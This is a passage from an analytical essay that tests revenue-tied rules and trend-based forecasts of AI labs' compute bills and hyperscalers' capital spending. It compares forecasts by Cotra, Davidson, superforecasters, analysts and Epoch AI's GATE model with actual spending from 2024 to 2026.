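A more careful forecaster at the end of 2025 could have extended the decline in φ. Anthropic's fitted value fell roughly threefold, from 59 to 19, and another proportional fall of the same size gives 6.2. That predicts $28 billion for 2026, almost exactly the estimated bill. OpenAI's fitted value fell from 7.0 to 4.6, and extending that decline to 3.0 predicts $39 billion, too low by a factor of 1.3. Two past values are too few to establish a trend, so the match for Anthropic may be luck. The method also barely relies on revenue, because when revenue grows at a constant rate, it cancels out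 of the calculation and the forecast just repeats the previous year's growth rate in spending.

### Run rates and staff costs

Year-end run rates, the figures that a forecaster would have had at the time, raise the rule's predictions, so the factors fall by a third to a half or a little more. With φ at 1, the factors for the compute bill are:

| Lab and revenue figure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
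| OpenAI, recognised | 7.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| OpenAI, run rate | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic, recognised | 59 | 19 | 6.3 |
| Anthropic, run rate | 24 | 7.3 | 3.2 |

Anthropic's revenue grew so fast that the size of the miss depends on which month's run rate the rule uses. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives a run rate of $87 million for January 2024, compared with the $100 million that Amodei gave for 2023. Using the January figure raises the 2024 factor from 24 to 28. By April 2026 the run rate was $30 billion, more than three times its level at the end of 2025. A forecaster who updated the rule with the April figure would have predicted a larger 2026 budget than Anthropic seems likely to have spent.

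Staff costs affect only OpenAI's research figure, since Anthropic reports compute separately. At φ = 1, the research factor with staff included is 7.8 for 2024 and 5.2 for 2025, compared with 5.0 and between 2.3 and 2.9 for R&D compute alone. Staff and other non-compute costs therefore account for up to half of the apparent miss.

The gap in research spending continued to narrow in 2026. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, puts OpenAI's research and development expense for the first quarter at $8.6 billion, an annual rate of $34.4 billion, or 2.6 times its 2025 revenue. The full-year multiple will be higher if the expense kept rising.

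The choices that most favour the rule are run-rate revenue, R&D compute only and φ at 1. With all three, OpenAI's factor is 2.5 for 2024 and between 1.4 and 1.8 for 2025. The rule still predicts too little spending, but by 2025 the miss is no larger than some of the errors in the data.

### Total revenue at Google and Meta

Alphabet and Meta could pay for AI out of all their sales, so a fairer version of the rule for them might use total revenue. Alphabet's revenue was about $307 billion in 2023, $350 billion in 2024 and $403 billion in 2025. Meta's was about $135 billion, $165 billion and $201 billion. Comparing their capital spending with φ at 0.2 gives:

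| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, company guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Meta | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

With φ at 1, the rule predicts too much for both Alphabet and Meta in every year, as expected, since few large companies could put all their sales into construction. The labs' factors fell from 2024 to 2026, but Alphabet's and Meta's rose because their capital spending grew much faster than their sales. For the same reason, growth-matching predicts too little. For 2026 it predicts $105 billion for Alphabet and $88 billion for Meta, and their guidance is 1.9 and 1.6 times as high.

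Alphabet expects about $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than the $132 billion profit it earned in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

However, these capital budgets cover much more than frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute that each lab uses, regardless of who owns it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind about 1.58 million, and Meta's frontier lab about 1 million.

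If DeepMind's compute cost as much per chip as OpenAI's, it spent about $15 billion on compute in 2025. The rule with φ at 0.2 predicts $70 billion, more than four times as much. The real gap is wider because Google's chips cost it less than rented ones. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million chips, and even at the top of that range, the prediction is almost three times too high. A φ of 0.2 therefore gives a prediction more than twenty times too low for OpenAI and several times too high for DeepMind, though the two labs used roughly the same amount of computing that year.

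### Anthropic's compute bill in 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue passed its compute bill. This did not rescue the yearly rule, because the yearly factor is the product of two numbers:

factor at φ = 1 = (spending / revenue in the same year) × growth in revenue

In 2025 Anthropic spent $1.60 on compute for each dollar of revenue, and its revenue grew 11.9-fold, so its compute spending was 19 times its 2024 revenue. In 2026 it is on course to spend about $0.57 for each dollar of revenue, but its revenue is growing about elevenfold, so its compute spending would be 6.3 times its 2025 revenue. A lab can cover its whole compute bill from current revenue and still spend six times what the rule allows, because the rule is based on the previous year's much smaller revenue.

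A shorter lag fixes most of this. The table applies the rule to Anthropic's quarterly figures, using the revenue of the quarter before.

| Quarter | Compute bill, $ billion | Previous quarter's revenue, $ billion | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | Bill as a share of the same quarter's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 1.39 | 0.376 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 177% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.05 | 0.787 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 148% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.95 | 1.382 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 145% |
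| Q1 2026 | 3.39 | 2.040 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 72% |
| Q2 2026 | 5.56 | 4.731 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 48% |
| Q3 2026 | 9.86 | 11.555 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 58% |

Most of the quarterly compute figures are estimates, but they add up to the reported first-half totals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, and the estimates come to $2.33 billion and $8.95 billion.

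By the third quarter of 2026, the quarterly rule predicted slightly too much spending with φ at 1, but with φ at 0.5, actual spending was still 1.7 times the prediction. The steady fall in the ratio of actual to predicted spending suggests that no fixed φ would have fitted all six quarters, even with a lag of only three months.

Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic's compute bill rose from 48% of revenue to 58% in one quarter, as compute spending grew by 77% and revenue by 47%. Revenue had grown by 144% the quarter before, so compute may partly have been catching up with customers Anthropic had already gained. A revenue-tied rule describes that kind of delayed response, though one quarter isn't enough to establish that this is what happened.

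Prices complicate the comparison. About $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for expensive short-term capacity. If a multi-year contract would have halved the cost of that capacity, the total bill would have been about $7.4 billion, or 43% of revenue, and the gap would have continued to narrow. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Under the rule, lower revenue means a smaller compute budget, but customers who pay less per request tend to make more requests, which requires more compute.

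OpenAI's committed spending for 2026 is about 1.5 times its likely revenue for the year, up from 1.3 times in 2025. The gap closed at only one lab, in a year when that lab's sales grew more than tenfold.

### How firm these factors are

The test for compute bills has six observations from two companies. They are not independent, because both labs bought from the same few chipmakers and cloud companies and raised money in the same boom. OpenAI's three bills are estimates or commitments, and Anthropic's 2026 total includes a quarter that had not finished when it reported. Anthropic's 2024 factor of 59 is also fragile because its 2023 sales were only $41 million, and another $41 million that year would have halved the factor.

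The sample is also biased towards finding underprediction, because companies count as frontier labs partly by spending a great deal. With φ at 1, the rule would have given Anthropic $41 million for compute in 2024, less than a tenth of what it had spent in 2023. A lab that kept to such a budget would probably have fallen behind the frontier and been left out of this comparison. These are still the right companies to study when forecasting the most capable models, but the factors are too high to describe how AI companies in general set their budgets.

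The size of the miss is therefore uncertain, but the rule clearly underestimated compute bills for φ up to 1, at least with a yearly lag. With φ at 1, it predicted a total compute bill of $3.7 billion for OpenAI in 2025. Zitron reports from the audited accounts that OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.05 billion that year in cost of revenue alone. Research payments to Microsoft bring the total to about $14 billion, even without a 20% revenue share.

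## How forecasts that ignored revenue did

A revenue-tied rule is worth using only if it does better than forecasts that ignore revenue. Several of those forecasts, including one from 2020, came within about a factor of two of the cost of the largest training run of 2025. The benchmark is Grok 4's final training run, which cost about $490 million in 2025 at rental prices. If a developer paid for a larger run that year without disclosing it, the underprediction factors below are too low.

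### A billion-dollar run by 2025

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a report on when developers could afford enough compute to train AI that would transform the economy. To do this, she needed to predict the cost of the largest training run for every year of the century. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects Cotra's reasoning.

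Cotra assumed that the cost of the largest training run would double about every six months and reach $1 billion by 2025. She thought this pace was consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies such as Google. She also guessed that the largest unpublished run already cost $2–8 million. Reaching $1 billion from there takes seven to nine doublings, so even doubling every seven to nine months would have been enough to do it in five years.

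For 2025 to 2040, Cotra worked backwards from what a company could raise if it believed a training run would produce transformative AI. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash. Cotra thought such a company might borrow 10–50% of its market value, which would add $100–500 billion. Salaries, data and experiments would use much of that money, so she put the run at $100 billion in 2040. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two.

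She then capped the cost at about 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which she assumed would grow 3% a year. Her reference points were the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. None of these steps uses AI revenue.

Grok 4 cost about half of the $1 billion Cotra forecast and 1.6 times her conservative forecast of $300 million. The $1 billion was in 2020 dollars, and adjusting for inflation lowers the first ratio to about 0.4. In 2022 she lowered her estimate of the chance of a $1 billion run by 2025. She also expected the largest run to be one that its developer never released. OpenAI spent $8.5–10.6 billion on R&D compute in 2025, enough to include such a run, so her $1 billion forecast may have been closer than Grok 4's cost suggests.

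Cotra's growth rate after 2025 looks worse. She forecast that spending would double every two years, or grow 1.4-fold a year, but the cost of the largest runs grew 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. If costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4, the largest run of 2030 will cost about $39 billion, compared with about $6 billion on her path.

### Davidson's growth rate and Crox's comparison

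Tom Davidson built on Cotra's work in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He simulated an economy in which spending on training runs rises while research improves chips and software. John Crox's 2025 review of the model, *Takeoff speeds update*, lists the original settings. The share of world output spent on chips grows 19% a year, the share of that computing used for training grows 54.75%, and world output grows 3%:

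1.19 × 1.5475 × 1.03 ≈ 1.9

Davidson forecasts that spending on training will grow 1.9-fold a year. Crox, using Epoch AI's data, puts the actual rate at about 2.5-fold. Renting the compute to train GPT-4 cost $78 million. If costs had grown from there at Davidson's rate, a training run in mid-2025 would have cost about $350 million, which is too low by a factor of 1.4.

The larger error was in algorithms. In Epoch AI's data, effective compute, which includes the gains from better algorithms, grew about twelvefold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original model. Putting Epoch AI's rates into the model moved its date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also raised his estimate of how much AI research 2024 systems could already do, and the two changes together brought the date to around 2030.

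The blogger Scott Alexander used this comparison in 2026 to ask why Cotra's dates had come out so late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he concludes that she and Davidson were "pretty close" on willingness to spend and the price of computation, but mainly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Cotra had based her estimate largely on one paper on image recognition and had warned that she had studied this input least.

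Davidson underestimated spending by a factor of 1.3 for each year of his forecast, and algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.3.

Alexander's "pretty close" is generous if spending means the cost of a training run. He treats the length of runs as a separate factor and puts growth in raw compute at 3.6-fold a year, which is also the product of Epoch AI's growth rates for the number of chips, running time and chip speed. He was therefore probably comparing the forecasts with growth in the number of chips, which was 1.69-fold a year, slightly below Davidson's 1.9. But longer runs cost more, and chips multiplied by running time grew 2.6-fold a year. After three years, a forecast at Davidson's rate would be less than half the actual figure.

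Crox forecast that developers would train the frontier models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion. He considered this affordable because Google had spent $47 billion on research and development in a year. OpenAI's Abilene site, in service in 2026, cost about $32 billion. In a reply under the article, someone who appears to be Crox accepted that the data centres would very likely cost more than he had forecast.

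### What superforecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and the trends behind them. Eighty were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity. One question was how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median answer was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million.

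OpenAI had probably spent more than the superforecasters' median of $35 million on a single training run before the tournament closed in October 2022. It had finished training GPT-4 that summer, at a cost of $40 million by the lowest estimate, but had not yet released it. By the end of 2024, the largest run was probably GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimated cost about $400 million, eleven times the median.

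The forecasters also expected slow growth afterwards. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) converts their answers for 2024 and 2050 into yearly growth rates. Superforecasters' answers implied 6.4–11% a year and experts' answers 5.7–19.5%. Epoch AI assumed 34–91% in its Direct Approach, a model that extrapolates trends to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. At 11%, $35 million grows to only $39 million in a year, and Grok 4 cost about thirteen times as much. The tournament's rates are averages over 26 years, however, so they could include a few years of fast growth followed by a long plateau.

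Epoch AI's assumption was also too low for 2025, by a factor of 2.2 to 4.5. It started at $60 million for 2023 and grew 34–91% a year, which gives $110–220 million for 2025.

Hadshar reproduces the teams' written arguments for their low numbers. Some forecasters thought costs had been stuck near $10 million for years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, a shortage of training text, or better algorithms that would make large budgets unnecessary. One team suggested recent spending had been partly for show and that companies might be "about to come to their senses". That argument resembles a revenue-tied rule, since it assumes that spending must soon fall back to what AI can earn.

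Another team extended an old trend and projected that a single project would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. Since no company had that much to spend, the team expected growth to stop. The trend did break, but the cost of the largest runs kept growing more than twofold a year.

### Extending the cost trend to 2030

*The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, April 2024) reported an Epoch AI projection that the most expensive model of 2030 would cost $140 billion. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called it "a naive extrapolation based on historical data" and not his considered forecast. He said compute for the largest runs was growing fourfold a year and efficiency 1.3-fold, so costs were roughly tripling.

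Meyer's $140 billion projection appears to be for the cost of a training run, because $78 million in March 2023, tripling every year, reaches about that amount at the start of 2030. At that rate, a run in July 2025 would cost about $1 billion, twice the estimate for Grok 4. But Meyer calls the $140 billion a "hardware cost", which could also mean the price of buying the machines. GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million, and growth at a constant rate from there to $140 billion would reach about $10 billion in mid-2026. The equipment at Abilene cost about 2.5 times that much.

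Cottier and colleagues' slower growth rate, 2.4-fold a year, fits better. Applied to the same $78 million, it gives $600 million for July 2025, a factor of 0.8. For mid-2026 it gives about $1.4 billion, inside the $1–3 billion range for that year's largest run. Their data ended in 2023, so this is an out-of-sample test of the trend. The two rates give similar results over a couple of years, but by 2030 the 2.4-fold rate gives only about $30 billion, less than a quarter of $140 billion.

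Inside knowledge did not guarantee a better forecast. Meyer also recalls that Amodei suggested in August 2023 that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. If he meant the cost of a training run, that was about twenty times too high. If he meant the cost of a cluster, he was much closer, since xAI's enlarged Colossus cost about $7 billion.

### Analysts and hyperscalers' capital spending

Stock-market analysts' annual forecasts of hyperscalers' capital spending were too low three years in a row. Goldman Sachs analysts reported in December 2025 that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 had implied growth of about 20%, and that actual growth exceeded 50% both times. For Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together, 20% growth would have meant spending about $185 billion in 2024 and $300 billion in 2025. They spent $250 billion and $413 billion, about 1.4 times those amounts.

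Goldman Sachs put the consensus forecast for 2026 at $527 billion. The same four companies now expect to spend $720–740 billion, again about 1.4 times the forecast. Goldman's total also includes Oracle, so the ratio for the four companies alone is somewhat higher.

Being off by a factor of 1.4 is a small error next to those for the labs, but it compounds over several years. A forecast of 20% growth every year from 2023 would have given $266 billion for 2026, too low by a factor of 2.7.

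Analysts took revenue into account. Their forecast of 20% growth in spending was close to the 2025 sales growth of Alphabet (15%) and Meta (22%), so the consensus was in effect close to a rule that spending grows as fast as total revenue. Analysts also rely heavily on companies' own spending guidance, which began too low for 2026.

### The forecasts compared

The table gives amounts in billions of dollars. The rows for Davidson and for Cottier and colleagues apply their growth rates starting from GPT-4's rental cost.

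| Forecast | Year made | Measure | Predicted | Actual | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Largest run, 2025 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Cotra, conservative | 2020 | Largest run, 2025 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Largest run, 2025 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 13 |
| Tournament, experts | 2022 | Largest run, 2025 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.49 | 7–8 |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | 2023 | Largest run, 2025 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.49 | 2.2–4.5 |
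| Davidson | 2023 | Largest run, 2025 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| Amodei | 2023 | Largest run, 2025 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Cottier and colleagues | 2024 | Largest run, 2025 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.8 |
| Epoch AI, $140 billion line | 2024 | Largest run, 2025 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Crox | 2025 | Cluster for 2027 models | 10 | 32 | 3.2 |
| Analysts' consensus | 2025 | Capital spending, 2026 | 527 | 720–740 | 1.4 |

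The worst misses came from people who used their judgement to depart from the trend, in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a similar result for the tournament's first 38 questions to resolve. Individual forecasters failed to beat a program that simply extended the current trend, and so did the group median, though it was much more accurate than a typical individual. Most of those questions had nothing to do with AI spending, and many concerned things that change slowly, which makes extending the trend more accurate.

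On final training runs, the revenue-tied rule with φ between 0.2 and 0.5 does about as well for OpenAI as the trends do, but worse than they do for xAI.

Compute bills allow a closer comparison, because the growth-matching rule makes predictions for the same labs and years. The simplest trend forecast repeats a lab's most recent growth rate. Another applies Cottier and colleagues' 2.4-fold rate to last year's bill. These are the underprediction factors:

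| Lab and year | Growth-matching | Last growth rate repeated | 2.4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2025 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI 2026 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic 2025 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic 2026 | 0.33 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Forecasts were typically off, in either direction, by a factor of 2.0 for growth-matching, 1.5 for the repeated growth rate and 1.3 for 2.4-fold growth. The proportional rule with φ at 1 was off by a factor of 3.8 to 19. Revenue, in the forms tested, therefore did not improve the forecasts for these two labs. The 2.4-fold rule may have succeeded partly by luck, because Cottier and colleagues measured the cost of training runs, not whole compute bills, and four observations are too few to distinguish 2.4-fold growth from 3-fold.

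### Where a trend has to fail

A trend forecast extends past spending without modeling its causes, so it works for as long as whatever drives spending keeps growing at the same pace. Suppose investors give a lab money in proportion to its revenue, and revenue grows 2.4-fold every year. A forecaster who extends past spending will be right every year without knowing that revenue matters, and that record would contain no sign of a coming slowdown. The good fit from 2023 to 2026 therefore doesn't show how much revenue influenced spending, if it did at all.

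The result also depends on which period's trend the forecaster extends. Hadshar mentions an influential 2018 OpenAI post, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. If spending had grown at that rate from GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million in 2020, a run in 2025 would have cost more than $400 billion. Later analyses with more data found a doubling time of about six months.

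Even a well-chosen trend can miss badly when growth changes pace. The four hyperscalers' capital spending was nearly flat between 2022 and 2023, so repeating that growth would have given a forecast of about $154 billion for 2024, when actual spending was 1.6 times as high. The same method was then almost exact for 2025 and about 7% too low for 2026. For chip sales, a trend fitted to 2023 alone would have predicted too much. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in the surge of 2023.

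Training costs cannot keep growing this fast indefinitely. Cotra capped the cost of a run at 1% of American GDP, which is now about $300 billion. The cost would reach that cap in 2030 if it tripled every year, or in 2032 if it grew 2.4-fold a year. Lennart Heim, who works on compute governance, warned in 2023 that by the mid-2030s training a single model could in theory cost more than American GDP.

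*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that OpenAI's R&D compute grew from 2018 to 2025 at nearly the same rate as the length of task its models could complete half the time. If the link is causal, as the paper's model implies, slower growth in compute would slow the growth in task length in proportion.

Most of these forecasters knew that compute growth had to slow, and they added economic limits by hand. Davidson let training take at most 10% of the world's AI computing, which in his original settings cuts the growth of training compute to about 25% a year after 2029. Crox slowed compute growth from 2025 because he thought companies were unlikely to spend nearly $1 trillion unless AI seemed very close to doing all human work. Cotra, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, described her spending path as a simple trendline she had not thought much about.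 She added in a comment that the boom was "pretty unsustainable" if it did not lead to transformative AI.

Cotra's and Davidson's limits were not due to take effect until after 2026, so the record so far does not test them. It covers only the earlier period, in which extrapolating a straight line and assuming optimistic investors can give the same forecast.

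## Models in which investors look ahead

A look-ahead model replaces the budget with a stopping rule. Investors keep spending as long as they expect another dollar to bring back more than it costs, and they stop when the two are equal. For equipment that lasts several years, the rule is:

expected extra income per year from the last dollar = r + δ

The last dollar invested has to earn r + δ a year after running costs, where r is the yearly return that investors require and δ is the share of its value that the equipment loses each year. If investors require 15% and chips lose 25%, that dollar has to earn 40 cents a year. Past revenue does not appear in the formula.

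Suppose a lab called Birch earns $1 billion this year and is deciding how much to spend on chips that will be worthless after next year. With δ at 1 and r at 25%, the last dollar spent must bring in $1.25 next year. If Birch spends $I billion, it expects next year's revenue to be $7.5√I billion. The last dollar brings in $3.75/√I, which equals $1.25 when I is 9. Birch should therefore spend $9 billion, nine times its current revenue, and expects revenue of $22.5 billion next year.

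The 7.5 could be the average of two equally likely outcomes, 15 and zero. Birch would still spend $9 billion if its investors care only about the average, but it would lose everything half the time. Halving the chance of success to one in four would cut the best budget to a quarter, or $2.25 billion.

### How GATE works

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) applies the same principle to the whole world economy. In the model, a single imaginary decision-maker, called a social planner, controls all the world's output, knows the future, and chooses investment to give people the most valuable consumption over time.

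The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), begins with the stock of computing hardware:

yearly change in compute = hardware bought, in dollars × H − 0.3 × compute

H is chip performance per dollar. Research raises H and also improves software, which makes all existing chips more productive. The planner can't simply buy any number of chips at the list price, because chip factories take years to build. Rearranging the paper's adjustment-cost equation gives the average price as a multiple of the list price:

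price multiple = ((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × g)

where g is the year's purchases as a share of the existing stock. With the default values, a = 2 years and χ = 4, buying half as much compute as already exists costs 3.75 times the list price, and buying as much as already exists costs ten times.

More compute lets the planner train larger models, which can do more of the economy's tasks. Between a starting level of effective training compute and the level needed for every task, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

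f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start)

The default for C_full is 10^36.5 FLOP, a central estimate from Cotra's 2020 report. The default for C_start is about 10^30.6 FLOP, so each tenfold increase in compute automates another 15% of tasks. The largest training run at the start of the simulation used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Running a trained model for longer on each task can substitute for up to about 300 times more training compute, so the first new tasks can be automated when the largest run is roughly 200 times its starting size. The planner therefore spends on compute through a long period in which the extra compute automates almost nothing new.

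Compute that is not training models runs "digital workers", copies of the AI doing the tasks it has learned. They enter a standard formula for output:

output = A × (labour on all tasks)^0.65 × (other capital)^0.35

A is a constant. Human and digital workers count equally on automated tasks, but plentiful work on one task only partly makes up for scarce work on another. If AI did a third of all tasks in unlimited quantities and human workers did not switch tasks, total effective labour would rise only 1.9-fold.

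Finally, the planner maximises the sum of people's satisfaction from consumption, discounted at 5% a year, subject to one budget:

consumption + compute + hardware R&D + software R&D + other investment ≤ world output

GATE differs from a revenue-tied rule mainly in its budget. The planner can spend any part of world output on AI, including the income of farms, hospitals and car makers, even if AI has not yet earned anything.

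| Default setting | Value |
|---|---|
| World output | $110 trillion a year |
| Spending on compute at the start | $200 billion a year |
| Hardware R&D at the start | $100 billion a year |
| Software R&D at the start | $5 billion a year |
| Tasks that AI can do at the start | 10% |

### Trillions at once

GATE predicts that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times its level when Epoch AI published the model in March 2025. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much. In the default run, about 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, goes into AI immediately. Three months after GATE, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output.

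They explain the size of the number by the value of the labor AI could replace. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all that work, reaching full automation six months sooner would be worth up to $25 trillion, before discounting and the cost of running the machines. A planner who is certain that automation will come is therefore willing to spend enormous sums to speed it up.

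Actual spending was far lower. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had combined capital budgets of $413 billion in 2025, and Fitzgerald's total for 2026 is $720–740 billion. Adding $38 billion for xAI and four smaller cloud companies, and the $105 billion of R&D in GATE's starting values, brings the 2025 total to $556 billion. The 2026 rows below apply fixed shares of output to a world economy that grows 3% a year from $110 trillion, so they are illustrations and not published predictions.

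| Comparison | GATE, $ trillion | Actual, $ trillion | Times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, default run | 25 | 0.41 | 61 |
| 2025, default run, broader count | 25 | 0.56 | 45 |
| 2026, 10% of world output | 11.7 | 0.73 | 16 |
| 2026, 24% of world output | 28 | 0.73 | 38 |

The default run's underprediction factor for 2025 is about 0.02, so its prediction was roughly 50 times too high. The proportional rule's worst error was about as large in the other direction, with a prediction for Anthropic in 2024 that was 59 times too low.

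AI capital spending is only slowly approaching GATE's level of 10% of world output. A 2026 Goldman Sachs model, quoted in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026), implies spending of about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. GATE's level would be about $13.5 trillion in 2031, roughly eight times as much.

Epoch AI recommended reading these results as a qualitative description of how automation might unfold, not as forecasts, and its documentation warns that the software sometimes fails to find the true optimum. Potlogea and Ho consider the default run "far too aggressive to be plausible", and they call its prediction of 23% growth in the world economy in 2027 "extremely unlikely". In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, two outside economists reacted similarly to the growth figure. The comparison with actual spending therefore tests the assumption of perfect foresight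 more than Epoch AI's skill at forecasting.

### Three ways to lower the prediction

GATE's developers built three optional corrections for forces that might hold investment back.

The first deals with benefits that developers cannot capture. Competitors copy a company's better training methods and customers get cheaper products, so the company has less reason to pay for the research than society does. GATE represents this with an "R&D wedge", a number by which the planner divides the apparent effect of research spending. Potlogea and Ho set it to 10, and investment in 2025 barely changed, probably because the wedge applies only to research on chips and software. The planner counts the full social benefit of every chip it buys, whereas a real company would count only what its customers pay.

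Investor uncertainty has a larger effect. In the basic model, the planner knows exactly how much compute it takes to automate each task. When uncertainty is included, Potlogea and Ho's planner sees an even chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks and an even chance that it will eventually do them all. The planner can't tell which is true until AI reaches 30%, so it has to spend for years before finding out. With this uncertainty added to the wedge, investment in 2025 falls from 24% of world output to about 15%, or some $16.5 trillion, which is still 40 times what the four hyperscalers spent.

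The fall is much smaller than in Birch's model, where the budget drops by three quarters when the chance of success halves. This is partly because failure is worth nothing in Birch's model, while GATE's planner still gets AI that does 30% of the world's work.

The third correction concerns workers who lose their tasks to AI. By default they move at once to tasks that AI cannot do, which eases the bottleneck there. With the friction switched on, nobody ever changes tasks. In the example where AI does a third of tasks in unlimited quantities, effective labour rises 2.8-fold if the displaced workers move and 1.9-fold if they don't. Both are extremes, because people retrain and change jobs slowly.

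Potlogea and Ho report how all three corrections together affect growth but give no investment figure for that combination. In the default run, world growth can pass 20% a year once AI does 30% of tasks. With all three corrections, growth is 12% a year when AI does 40% of tasks, about the rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the last century.

They are not certain why actual investment is so much lower. The possible reasons they give include the risk of regulation or heavy taxes, the difficulty of automating physical work, and people's tendency to assume that the future will resemble the past. They suggest that the gap is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

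The second explanation deserves more weight. GATE has no companies, so nobody in it has to raise money, win customers or fear that a rival's cheaper model will wipe out the profit. It also has no interest rates or prices, so nobody can check it against what financial markets expect. Raising the adjustment costs could make the model match actual spending in 2025, but it wouldn't explain that spending, and Potlogea and Ho worry about forcing the model to produce a desired result.

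### Working backwards from the spending

Another approach is to infer what companies believed from what they spent. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, do this for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. In their model, companies follow the stopping rule above, with a required return of 15% and yearly depreciation of 25%. The capital stock they want is then proportional to productivity, so if they come to believe that AI capital has become twice as productive, they want twice as much of it.

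The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, they had 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of capital. Wachter and Wachter put total investment from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, using company forecasts for 2026 and their own estimates for 2027. They then assume a single jump in productivity just before 2024, after which the companies build everything they want in the first year and only replace equipment after that:

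size of jump = (2,452 / 620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

The companies invested as if AI capital had become 2.7 times as productive. Calculated separately for each company, the figure ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Including the higher 2026 guidance that companies gave in October raises the overall figure only slightly.

The model matches the four-year total exactly because Wachter and Wachter chose the size of the jump to match it. A more demanding test is whether it gets each year right. The table below shows the yearly spending that their assumptions imply, in billions of dollars. The last column shows a variant in which companies each year close only a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want. Wachter and Wachter use that speed for the years after 2028. Using it from 2024 instead requires a jump of about 3.5 to reach the same total.

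| Year | Actual or expected | Everything built at once | A third of the gap each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,202 | 664 |
| 2025 | 381 | 417 | 621 |
| 2026 | 755 | 417 | 593 |
| 2027 | 1,090 | 417 | 574 |

Neither version fits. The first is five times too high in 2024 and 2.6 times too low in 2027. Slower building reduces both errors, but spending still falls every year when it should rise. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the standard theory of adjustment costs predicts slowing investment after a single shock, "whereas the data show acceleration". They leave the modelling of delays in chip factories and power supply to later research.

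Perhaps companies raised their expectations every year rather than responding to a single shock. If they always built exactly the capital they wanted, their budgets imply an expected productivity gain relative to 2022 of 1.1-fold in 2024, 1.5-fold in 2025, 2.3-fold in 2026 and 3.5-fold in 2027. This version fits every year perfectly, but only because each year's expected gain is calculated from that year's spending.

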